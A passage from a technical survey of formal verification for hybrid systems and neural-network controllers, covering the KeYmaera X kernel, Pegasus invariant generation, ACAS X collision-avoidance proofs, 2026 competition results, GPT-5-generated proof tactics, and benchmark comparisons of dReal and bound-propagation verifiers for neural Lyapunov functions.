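x + v²/(2b) + (1 + A/b)(εv + Aε²/2) ≤ m.

The extra term is the most that E can grow in ε seconds of acceleration. With v = 20, A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 0.5, the obstacle must be at least 54.35 metres away, because the car could travel 10.25 metres while speeding up to 21 metres per second and would then need 44.1 metres to stop.

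The proof for the whole program is an induction over the loop, with E ≤ m as the invariant. The invariant holds at the start, and each pass through the loop preserves it whichever action the controller chooses. It also implies x ≤ m, so the car is safe after any number of decisions.

A flowpipe tool would need numerical ranges for these quantities. It could start with speeds between 19 and 21 metres per second and braking rates between 5 and 8, and compute the next five seconds, by which time every such car has stopped. The result would apply only to those ranges. No fixed time horizon covers every b above 0, because a car at 20 metres per second takes 20/b seconds to stop. HyTech could leave the position of a railway sensor unspecified, but it requires rates that don't depend on the current state, and here x changes at the rate v. A flowpipe tool does have the advantage that nobody needs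 to think of E.

Cordwell and Platzer (2019), in *Towards Physical Hybrid Systems*, make the same comparison with dReach and related methods. Those methods check a limited number of steps, while induction covers loops that run for any length of time. The paper also describes a drawback of exact logic. Suppose a train must stay below a speed of 100, and its controller brakes as soon as it reaches 100. Exact logic counts this model as unsafe because the train is at 100 for a single instant. Cordwell and Platzer added an operator to the logic that ignores such isolated instants. The operator is much stricter than dReal's tolerance, since a train that stayed at 100 for a millisecond would still be unsafe.

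### The kernel and what it relies on

The kernel is the exact program at the centre of KeYmaera X. Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues reported in *KeYmaera X* (2015) that it had about 1,700 lines of code, and the project's web page now gives about 2,000. The kernel contains a list of axioms, 49 in the 2015 version, and a few rules for combining them. Under the axiom for choice, a property holds after every run of "α or β" exactly when it holds after every run of α and after every run of β. To apply this axiom to the car, the kernel replaces α with accelerating and β with braking, and checks that the replacement is legitimate.

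Only the kernel can create the data object that represents a proved statement. Programs called tactics run outside the kernel and select which axioms to use and in what order. For example, one tactic takes a loop and a proposed invariant and produces the three goals of the induction. Because tactics can't create proved statements themselves, a faulty tactic can't produce a false theorem, just as a faulty semidefinite solver can't cause HOL Light to prove one.

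Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, argues that this makes soundness easier to achieve, because people need to check only a few simple rules, and only once. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (Tan and Platzer, 2020) supports his argument for a different kind of property, that a system eventually reaches a target. When Tan and Platzer tried to derive existing methods for proving this property from the axioms, several turned out to be unsound as published.

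One common mistake is to overlook that a solution can stop existing. Suppose x′ = 1 and y′ = y², with x = 0 and y = 1 at the start. Although x grows at a constant rate, it never reaches 2, because y = 1/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1 and the solution ends as x approaches 1. Tan and Platzer corrected the methods by adding the missing conditions and implemented them in KeYmaera X. This took about 1,500 lines of tactics and minor changes to about 155 lines of the kernel.

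The trusted base includes more than the kernel. Applying the axioms to the program and its differential equations leaves statements about real numbers, such as "if b > 0 and x + v²/(2b) ≤ m, then x ≤ m". KeYmaera X sends these to the SMT solver Z3, to Mathematica or to the related Wolfram Engine, and accepts the answer. Each of these programs is far larger than the kernel, and an error in one could make a false theorem look proved. The result also depends on Scala, the kernel's programming language.

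KeYmaera X stores each arithmetic fact separately, so a user can reduce this dependence by sending a fact to a second solver. KeYmaera X can also check evidence for some facts itself, though this is slower than using the best external solvers. As of 2026, its developers were still working on a solver with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

A second solver can't always confirm a result. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in the theorem-proving edition of *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe results from HHLPy, another hybrid-system prover with similar rules. Its developers found that Z3 and Wolfram Engine could both prove most of the arithmetic statements it produced, but that some were provable by only one of them.

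The kernel also can't check whether a formula describes the intended system. If someone adds x ≤ m to the car's domain constraint, the formula excludes every run in which the car passes the obstacle. KeYmaera X can then correctly prove that even a car without brakes never passes it, but the proof is useless for showing that a real car is safe.

### Pegasus: guessing invariants

When KeYmaera X can't prove a property of a differential equation directly, it calls Pegasus, a separate program that searches for invariants. Sogokon, Mitsch and colleagues (2020), in *Pegasus*, explain that the program can use numerical procedures and rules of thumb freely because KeYmaera X proves every suggested invariant again from the axioms. They contrast this with HHL Prover (an older relative of HHLPy), whose users must also trust its procedures for generating and checking invariants.

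Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. If the equations and the proposed invariant use only polynomials, an algorithm can always decide whether the invariant is correct, and the axioms of differential dynamic logic are strong enough to prove every correct one. In principle, one could find invariants by writing a polynomial with unknown coefficients and using an exact solver to find values that work. But the solver's running time can be doubly exponential in the number of variables, and every unknown coefficient counts as a variable.

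Pegasus therefore tries cheaper methods, beginning with a search for quantities that never change. For the braking car, it can start from

a₀ + a₁x + a₂v + a₃x² + a₄xv + a₅v².

The rate of change of this expression must be zero for all x and v. Setting each coefficient of that rate to zero gives a₂ = a₃ = a₄ = 0 and a₁ = 2ba₅. With a₅ = 1, the result is 2bx + v², which is E multiplied by 2b. The calculation takes only linear algebra and no numerical approximation.

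Most systems have no such quantity, so Pegasus next looks for polynomials whose sign can't change. After that, it uses the semidefinite solvers described earlier to look for barrier certificates. It rounds the numerical coefficients to fractions and checks the result exactly.

Sogokon and colleagues show why the check is necessary with an example. A numerical solver returned a barrier certificate that separated the starting states from the unsafe ones, and a plot of the surrounding area showed nothing wrong. A larger plot showed trajectories leaving the supposedly invariant region. The certificate's condition on the rate of change was false for larger values of the variables. A tool that didn't check the solver's answer would have reported a proof, but KeYmaera X rejects the candidate and needs another one.

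Exact checking also handles inequalities that hold with no margin. dReal can't be relied on to confirm that −2x⁴ is never positive, whatever the tolerance, but an exact arithmetic solver can do so easily.

Pegasus can combine several partial answers. On one problem with two variables, it first found that x₁ stays positive, then used that fact to find that x₂ does too. Within the region where both are positive, a barrier certificate of degree 2 was enough to prove safety. The final region has sharp corners, so no single polynomial certificate of this kind could have described it.

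In tests on 150 problems from the literature, this combined strategy solved 16 that none of the individual methods could solve. Seven of the 16 were artificial combinations of two smaller systems, which favour a strategy that can use a different method on each part. Finding an invariant nearly always took longer than checking it, because an invariant is a short formula and the kernel doesn't have to repeat the search that led to it. The extra trustworthiness therefore added little time. With dReal's proof trees, by contrast, checking one proof took more than a hundred times as long as finding it.

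### Proving that a numerical solution is accurate

Pegasus uses numerical methods to suggest invariants. Platzer and Qian (2024) proved in *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems* that the logic can also certify approximate solutions of differential equations, such as those a flowpipe tool computes.

The thermostat from the beginning shows how this can work. With the heater off, x′ = −0.1x, and the temperature starts at 20. Suppose a numerical program proposes the approximation p(t) = 20 − 2t + 0.1t² for the first time unit. Let e be the error, x − p. Its rate of change follows from the equation for x:

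e′ = −0.1e − 0.01t².

The error e starts at zero. If it were ever positive, it would be falling, so it can't rise above zero. Because e is never positive, −0.1e is never negative, and the error falls at a rate of at most 0.01t². So it stays between −t³/300 and 0. After one time unit, p is 18.1, so the temperature is between 18.096 and 18.1.

Each step here is a statement about rates of change that the axioms can prove, and the exponential function doesn't appear. The proof would have failed if p had been wrong, so it doesn't matter which program proposed p or whether that program has bugs.

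Platzer and Qian showed that such a proof always exists if the equations are polynomials with rational coefficients, the starting states form a closed and bounded set, and the time span is finite. Their procedure takes any sequence of approximations that converges to the true solution and any error bound above zero, and finds an approximation within that bound, together with a proof. The logic can therefore prove every true safety property of this kind if the safe set is bounded and open, meaning that it doesn't include its boundary.

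The last condition provides a margin. If the temperature stays strictly between 18 and 21 for one time unit, it stays some distance from both limits, and an approximation with a small enough error bound can show this. If the requirement is "at least 18" and the temperature touches 18 exactly, no error bound above zero is small enough to show whether the requirement is met. Platzer and Qian point out that a similar result for closed sets would answer a long-standing open question about whether a solution exactly reaches a given plane within a fixed time. dReal guarantees the exact answer in much the same cases, because a system with a margin remains safe when the tolerance is small enough.

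Immler's verified solver also gives trustworthy enclosures, but his proof applies to one algorithm, and any change to it requires a new proof. Platzer and Qian's procedure works with the output of any solver. They used it to bound the error of an approximate solution for a two-variable jet engine model, and confirmed the proofs in KeYmaera X. The theorem doesn't cover speed, so it isn't evidence that KeYmaera X could replace CORA on a system with thousands of variables.

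### The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X

The best-known industrial application is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. Katz and colleagues checked the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X gives pilots instructions to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. These are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

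ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, note that the table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions, too many to include in a hybrid-system proof. So they proved in KeYmaera X which advice would be safe in which situations, then compared the table with the result.

The model assumes that the other aircraft, called the intruder, keeps a constant vertical speed and that the two aircraft's relative horizontal speed is also constant. It also assumes that the pilot reacts to most advice within five seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches the advised speed. The pilot may climb faster than advised.

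Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and approaching each other at 800 feet per second, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If its pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches that climb rate after about 3.1 seconds and is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The intruder must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, so the advice is safe only if the intruder starts more than about 4,940 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 8,940 feet.

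This calculation follows the slowest climb that the advice permits. An aircraft that climbs faster is always above this path, so an intruder that stays safely below the path is also safely below the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for every type of advice, with the speeds, accelerations and distances left as variables. They proved that if each piece of advice satisfies the formula when ACAS X issues it, and the pilot follows it, no near collision can occur, however often the advice changes.

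They then examined the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where its advice conflicted with the theorem. In these cases, at least one response the advice permits leads to a near collision unless later advice prevents it. This isn't necessarily a design error, because ACAS X may give mild advice first and stronger advice later to avoid interrupting pilots too often. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also proved a weaker condition, under which advice is acceptable if a later correction can still keep the aircraft apart. They report that this condition was particularly useful for judging mild advice such as "do not climb", and that it revealed unexpected behaviour.

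The assumption about the intruder is the main weakness, because real pilots turn, climb and descend. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) call the restrictions in earlier analyses severe, and instead treat the encounter as a game between the two aircraft. The older proof still holds for its own model, and because its distances and speeds are variables, researchers can apply it to later versions of the table without redoing it.

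### The 2026 competition results

Mitsch and colleagues ran the theorem provers in three modes. In the scripted mode, the prover follows a proof a person prepared. In the hints mode, it receives some information, such as an invariant, and has to find the rest. In the automatic mode, it receives only the problem. The table shows how many problems KeYmaera X proved in each mode in 2025 and 2026.

| Category | Problems | Scripted, 2025 | Scripted, 2026 | Hints, 2025 | Hints, 2026 | Automatic, 2025 | Automatic, 2026 |
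|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 107 | 101 | 96 | 56 | 59 | 85 |
| Small hybrid systems | 61 | 60 | 60 | 52 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Games | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The largest improvement was in automatic proofs about nonlinear equations, where the share of problems proved rose from 42 to 60 percent. Mitsch and colleagues attribute this to simpler tactics, a better invariant generator and the use of several arithmetic solvers at once.

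The fall from 96 to 56 in the hints mode came from a change to KeYmaera X's command-line interface. In 2025, if a proof based on the user's hints failed, the prover went on to try its fully automatic method. The change removed this second attempt, so the prover could solve fewer problems with hints than without them. The fall doesn't mean that its reasoning became worse.

Mitsch and colleagues don't explain the smaller fall in the scripted mode, from 107 to 101, but they mention that time limits make proofs harder to repeat. KeYmaera X had 60 seconds for each nonlinear problem, and the proofs it found in 2026 took less than two seconds on average in every mode. HHLPy, which needs people to supply the invariants and the rules for proving them, verified 103 of the same 141 problems with a limit of 300 seconds.

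The case studies, which involve trains, aircraft and robots, are a better test of practical use. The automatic score on them remained at five out of eight, and Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the recent improvements have not yet helped much with such problems. They name language models as a possible way forward.

### Proofs by a language model

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*. The model writes an analysis of the problem, then proposes a tactic. KeYmaera X runs the tactic and reports where it failed. The model summarises the findings and tries again, until it finds a proof or the monetary budget runs out.

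They tested the method on five problems: a population of predators and prey, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a nuclear power plant's coolant system and an electrical oscillator. KeYmaera X's existing automation solved none of them. With GPT-5, it proved all five within a limit of eight runs and $24 per problem. When the model received a full list of its earlier attempts instead of a summary, it solved only two. A human expert had needed three days to prove the coolant problem. The experiments on that problem took less than an hour and a half and cost about $13.

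The predator and prey problem shows what such a proof contains. The prey population x and the predator population y follow

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy.

A forest department can add animals of either kind from time to time, but it doesn't know when it will next be able to. It must keep both populations above given minimums forever. The equations have an equilibrium at x = g/d and y = a/b, where neither population changes. If both populations start at or below these values, and the values are at least the required minimums, the department can add just enough animals to reach the equilibrium. The populations then stay there however long the wait is.

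GPT-5 expressed this idea as a 49-line tactic, which KeYmaera X accepted. Four of its lines prove 1 = 1, only to get around a bug that stops KeYmaera X from applying one of its rules. The bug blocks valid proofs but doesn't cause KeYmaera X to accept invalid ones.

The proof covers unlimited time and all permitted values of a, b, d and g, whereas a 2025 competition problem for reachability tools with the same kind of equations covered 3.64 time units. But the proof avoids most of the difficulty because the populations stay at a single point, the equilibrium. The department must add exactly g/d − x prey animals, which may not be a whole number, and if it misses the equilibrium slightly, the populations will start to oscillate. A population whose equilibrium equals its minimum would then fall below the minimum. A flowpipe starting from a small range of populations would show this, although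 it would cover only a limited time.

Kabra and colleagues also asked the model to design the control strategy from an informal description of what the user wanted. It succeeded on four of the five problems, with a limit of four runs and ten dollars each. It ran out of budget on the fifth, the coolant system. An earlier tool for the same task solved none of the five. The new method solved only two when the researchers fixed the search order, instead of letting the model choose which earlier guess to revise, and no longer let it write proofs for the difficult steps.

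In another variant, without the initial planning step, the model produced three strategies that passed every check, but one wasn't the strategy the user had described. The kernel guarantees that a strategy is safe according to the formal model. Only a person, or another fallible program, can judge whether the strategy matches a request in ordinary language.

Five problems are too few to estimate a general success rate, especially since the researchers chose problems that existing tools could not solve and counted each as solved if any permitted run succeeded. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones would probably do better. A low success rate would affect only the effort needed to find a proof, since KeYmaera X checks a tactic from GPT-5 the same way it checks one from a human expert.

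## Neural network controllers: the same question given to both kinds of method

The controller in a hybrid system can be a neural network. Engineers train the network either to imitate a slower control program or by trial and error in simulation. The trained network then sets how hard a car brakes or how fast a drone's rotors turn. Verifying such a system takes methods from both hybrid-system verification and neural network verification, because the network's output drives a physical process whose state becomes the network's next input. Researchers have also timed dReal and neural network verifiers on the same controllers.

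### How errors build up in the loop

In most benchmarks, the network reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between. Suppose a variable x follows x′ = u, where u is the network's output. The network reads x once per time unit and returns u = −0.5x, so each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

A verifier that bounds the network and the physical process separately gets a very different result, with bounds that widen by half at every step. If x is between −1 and 1, the network's output u is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next x is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the bounds reach ±57.7. Every calculation is correct, but the verifier doesn't account for how u depends on x, such as u being −0.5 when x is 1.

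Tools avoid most of this loss by bounding the output in terms of the input. Suppose bound propagation shows that u is within 0.01 of −0.5x. The next x is then within 0.01 of half the current one, and the bounds narrow to about ±0.02.

Some kinds of over-approximation occur at every step, however short, for instance when a tool replaces a complicated set with a simpler one. If each step shrinks the set by 1 percent and adds an error of 0.00001, the error builds up to 0.001. That is the entire tolerance in the CartPole benchmark, where a network balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle and angular speed must stay within 0.001 of zero for the last two seconds of a ten-second run, and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps. Sasaki, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in the neural-controller edition of *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, suggest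 that such frequent steps may make the bounds looser. No tool in that competition verified the full benchmark.

### Verisig: a network rewritten as differential equations

In 2019, Radoslav Ivanov, James Weimer and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania presented Verisig, which turns the network into a hybrid system. An existing flowpipe tool, Flow*, can then analyse the network and the physical process together.

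The method works for networks that use the sigmoid activation function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a fixed z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then g starts at ½ when t = 0, equals σ(z) when t = 1, and follows

g′ = z · g · (1 − g).

Flow* can therefore evaluate a sigmoid by solving this equation for one time unit. With z = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.881. If z can be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the flowpipe ends in a range that contains the interval [0.870, 0.891].

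Each layer of the network becomes a mode. The jump into the mode computes the layer's weighted sums and sets every g to ½. The mode then runs for one unit of artificial time while the physical variables stay constant. After the last layer, a jump passes the output to the physical process, which runs for one control period before the network's modes start again. The hyperbolic tangent activation works the same way, with g′ = z(1 − g²) and a starting value of 0. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no smooth equation of this kind.

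The translation is exact, so all the over-approximation comes from Flow*, which rounds outward. Its Taylor models record how the output depends on the state. But the translation adds many variables. A layer of 20 neurons needs 40, one for each weighted sum and one for each value of g. With four physical variables, that makes 44, and a polynomial of degree 4 in 44 variables can have 194,580 terms. Flow* also has to solve a differential equation for every layer at every control step to evaluate a function that has a simple formula.

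### The four tools of the 2026 competition

Verisig was entered in earlier editions of the hybrid-systems competition, but the four tools in the 2026 edition all bound the network directly. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, uses CROWN, a form of bound propagation, to find linear functions of the state that lie above and below the network's output. It inserts these into Taylor models of the physical motion. Flow* still computes those models but no longer has to solve equations for the neurons.

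CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the physical process. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models with interval arithmetic for the physical process. The fourth tool, immrax, combines CROWN with intervals or polytopes and represents the whole reachable set as a single trajectory of a larger system.

The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to verify some of the benchmarks on the same hardware. A dash means the tool has no entry.

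| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Cart with rotating weight, tanh network | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 4 | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | not verified |
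| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 227 (smaller starting set) | unknown | – | – |

CORA proved or disproved the property in 21 of its 23 instances, CROWN-Reach in 21 of 22, JuliaReach in 15 of 17 and immrax in all six it entered. CORA's total includes CartPole, where it proved the property for a starting set 40 percent as wide as the specified one in each of the four dimensions, or about 2.6 percent of the volume.

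No tool is fastest on every problem. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts and needed 58 minutes, whereas CORA finished in 33 seconds. But CORA could not settle the double pendulum problem, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute by splitting the starting set into 225 parts. Verification time also depends heavily on how the network was trained. On the navigation problem, CORA needed 412 seconds for a network with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs.

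The tools can also give different results because they analyse different systems. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the single pendulum, but immrax found a violation. immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum does miss its target. For an attitude-control problem, Sasaki, Althoff and colleagues list a violation for immrax in their table but describe the same property as verified in their text, so that result is unclear.

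The verdict on an aircraft benchmark can depend on which accelerations the pilot is assumed to choose. The networks advise an aircraft once per second for ten seconds, and the full specification covers several accelerations the pilot might choose each time. Some tools cannot handle all these choices efficiently, so the organisers allowed a single fixed pilot strategy instead. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a collision risk if the pilot always picks the worst one.

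The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation. Even so, the set of settled instances hardly changed from 2025. The proofs also cover only short periods, such as five seconds of cruise control.

### Neural Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else in a region, and decreases along every trajectory there. If the states with V ≤ c all lie inside the region, this proves that any trajectory starting among them stays there forever and approaches the equilibrium. A neural Lyapunov function is a network trained to compute such a V. Training penalizes violations of these conditions only at sample points, so a verifier has to check them across the whole region.

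For the system x′ = −x³, two ReLUs are enough to build a Lyapunov function. The network V = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is positive except at zero. Its slope is 1 for x > 0 and −1 for x < 0, so V changes at the rate −|x|³, which is negative except at zero.

The decrease in V shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, so dReal's tolerance can again produce false counterexamples nearby, and researchers leave out a small region around that point. Bound propagation has no such tolerance but has the same difficulty, because any box that touches the equilibrium contains points where V decreases arbitrarily slowly.

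In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together, with dReal as the verifier. In a loop like FOSSIL's, a learner adjusts both by gradient descent, and dReal supplies counterexamples for the next round of training. When dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the Lyapunov conditions hold everywhere outside the excluded region. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), the learner receives some false counterexamples because of dReal's tolerance. These may require extra training but can't make the final proof wrong.

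Other researchers then looked for faster verifiers. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used ReLU networks for both the controller and the Lyapunov function. With ReLUs, a verifier can use mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be integers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) used α,β-CROWN, a network verifier that combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. For each state in a box, either the Lyapunov function V must exceed a chosen level, which puts the state outside the claimed region, or V must decrease at the next time step. The verifier computes a lower bound for each alternative over the whole box. If either bound shows that its alternative always holds, the box is verified. Otherwise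 α,β-CROWN cuts the box along every dimension and checks the smaller boxes, many of them at once. The decrease is smallest near the equilibrium, so the researchers changed the cutting rule to favour cuts there.

α,β-CROWN has since become faster on this task. Its developers, in a description that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reprint in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that discarding parts of a box that cannot contain a counterexample reduced the running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to set up the same kind of check for barrier certificates. These can be easier near an equilibrium. If B strictly decreases wherever B = 0, no trajectory can cross from negative to positive values, and the equilibrium usually lies well away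 from that boundary.

### dReal and bound propagation on the same networks

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It tests dReal, α,β-CROWN and its own verifier on the same neural Lyapunov functions, which have hidden layers of 128 tanh neurons, with the same required precision. The systems are subject to small disturbances, so the proofs show that the state ends up near the equilibrium and stays there, without necessarily converging to it. The table shows some of the times, in seconds unless otherwise marked.

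| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Condition | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei's verifier (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1 | V is positive | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 | V is positive | 55 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 3 | V is positive | over 1 hour | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1 | V decreases | about 989 | 4.4 | 0.71 |
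| Unicycle | 2 | 1 | V decreases | 3.8 | failed | 1.9 |
| Unicycle | 2 | 2 | V decreases | out of memory | failed | 1.9 |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1 | V is positive | 33 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1 | V decreases | about 107 | failed | 1.3 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 | V is positive | over 1 hour | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 | V decreases | over 4 hours | failed | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 1 | V is positive | over 1 hour | 14 | 0.79 |
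| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 1 | V decreases | over 6 hours | failed | 506 |
| Robot arm | 8 | 1 | V is positive | over 1 hour | 11 | 9.1 |
| Robot arm | 8 | 1 | V decreases | over 12 hours | failed | 9.5 hours |

dReal's two approximate times leave out several runs. It timed out on two of four trials for the pendulum and three of four for the third-order system.

On the smallest network, dReal was 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. Adding a second hidden layer made dReal about 900 times slower but α,β-CROWN only about 1.4 times slower. With four or more state variables, dReal finished none of the checks in the table. But α,β-CROWN verified the decrease condition only for the pendulum. On four of the other systems, its bound calculation returned "not a number", and on the robot arm it stopped with an internal error.

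Only a small part of dReal's disadvantage comes from not using a GPU. On an ordinary processor, Wei's verifier checked the pendulum's decrease condition in 0.79 seconds, compared with 989 for dReal. The larger difference is in how the two tools bound a function's value over a box. Wei and colleagues point out that dReal doesn't use the function's derivatives, whereas their verifier also uses bounds on the second and third derivatives.

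Suppose a function's slope and second derivative never exceed 1 in magnitude. On an interval that extends a distance w either side of its midpoint, the value at the midpoint approximates the function to within w, and the tangent line there approximates it to within w²/2. Keeping the error within 0.0005 between −1 and 1 then requires 2,000 intervals with the midpoint value, but only 32 with the tangent line. In four dimensions, these counts become roughly 16 trillion and one million boxes. In Wei's test on the cart and pole, the verifier took over four hours with the simpler bounds and 13 seconds with the better ones.

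In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) timed four complete procedures, including training. They compared their own tool, also called Hyperlyve, with FOSSIL and LyZNet, which both use dReal, and with a method by Li and colleagues that uses α,β-CROWN. The table gives the total time in seconds, followed by the number of neurons in each hidden layer of the Lyapunov function. The time limit was one hour.

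| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable polynomial system | 2 | 12 (6) | 225 (30, 30) | 410 (40, 40) | 8.3 (8, 8) |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 703 (5) | 318 (30, 30) | 595 (40, 40) | 11 (8, 8) |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout (10) | 251 (16, 16) | 425 (64, 64) | 43 (24, 24) |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | timeout (10) | timeout | error (64, 64) | 3,194 (14, 14, 14) |
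| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 (10) | 150 (10, 10) | – | 7.0 (8, 8, 8) |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 (10) | – | – | 13 (8, 8, 8) |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout (10) | – | – | 77 (8, 8, 8) |

These figures are weaker evidence about the solvers, because each procedure trains a different function. LyZNet was faster than Li's method on all three systems that both solved, but Li's total includes a long preliminary stage, and the two methods prove stability for different regions. FOSSIL had the fastest time on the small epidemic models, using polynomial functions that suit dReal. It also found a polynomial Lyapunov function for the first system in the table. That system provably has none for the whole plane, but FOSSIL only needed one that works in a square.

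Hyperlyve combines exact geometry with bound propagation. A ReLU network divides the region into polyhedra, and V is linear within each one. If V is positive at every corner of a polyhedron other than the equilibrium, it is positive everywhere in that polyhedron except at the equilibrium. The slope of V is also constant within each polyhedron, so any curvature in the decrease condition comes from the system's equations. Hyperlyve checks that condition one polyhedron at a time, using bound propagation and branch and bound.

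This preparation greatly reduces splitting. For epidemic models with seven to ten variables, α,β-CROWN failed to verify the finished functions within an hour on a GPU, while Hyperlyve verified them in about three seconds without one. Yarbrough and colleagues call their tests sound and complete but acknowledge that the search for a violation of the decrease condition has no guaranteed finishing time.

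The procedures also leave out regions of very different sizes around the equilibrium. The radius is about 0.1 for Li's method, 0.01 for LyZNet, 0.0001 for FOSSIL and 0.000001 for Hyperlyve. The procedures haven't shown that V decreases inside these regions, so a trajectory might circle there instead of converging. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) covers the states near the equilibrium with a separate mathematical bound and uses dReal and α,β-CROWN for the rest.

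dReal also accepts a wider range of questions. Wei and colleagues had to describe the excluded region as a box for α,β-CROWN, because it accepts only linear constraints in the statement of a problem. In eight dimensions, a box has 63 times the volume of the ball that fits inside it, so α,β-CROWN had less to prove. dReal can use the ball itself, and it can also handle the solutions of differential equations. Some researchers divide the work accordingly. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025), dReal checks a quadratic Lyapunov function and α,β-CROWN checks the neural one.

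### Getting the network's specification from a proof

Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer start from a KeYmaera X proof that covers every controller of a certain kind, and then check that the network is of that kind. This avoids analysing the loop numerically.

The braking car from the KeYmaera X example shows how this works. Its proof allows any controller that brakes whenever the obstacle is too close. For a car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, brakes at 5 and decides every half second, "too close" means that the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v satisfy

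d < v²/10 + 0.7v + 0.35.

The only requirement for a network that chooses between accelerating and braking is therefore that it chooses braking for all such d and v. Checking this involves no differential equation and no repeated steps. If the check succeeds for every speed and distance that can occur, the car never passes the obstacle, however long it drives.

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they cannot handle the term v² directly. One could replace the curve with a straight line between its values at 10 and 20 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, the line would require braking at 35.85 metres instead of 33.35, so a safe network could fail the check. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer built a verifier, NCubeV, that divides polynomial constraints into simpler linear queries and treats possible counterexamples exactly. They proved some collision-avoidance scenarios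 safe for unlimited time and found the regions with counterexamples in others.

The combined result relies on KeYmaera X, its arithmetic solvers, NCubeV and the network verifier that NCubeV calls. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that the link between NCubeV and KeYmaera X is another weak point, because only a pen-and-paper argument shows that the property NCubeV proved is the one the KeYmaera X proof needs.

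Daggitt and colleagues address this with Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications. A user writes the requirement once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and into a statement for a theorem prover. It now supports the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

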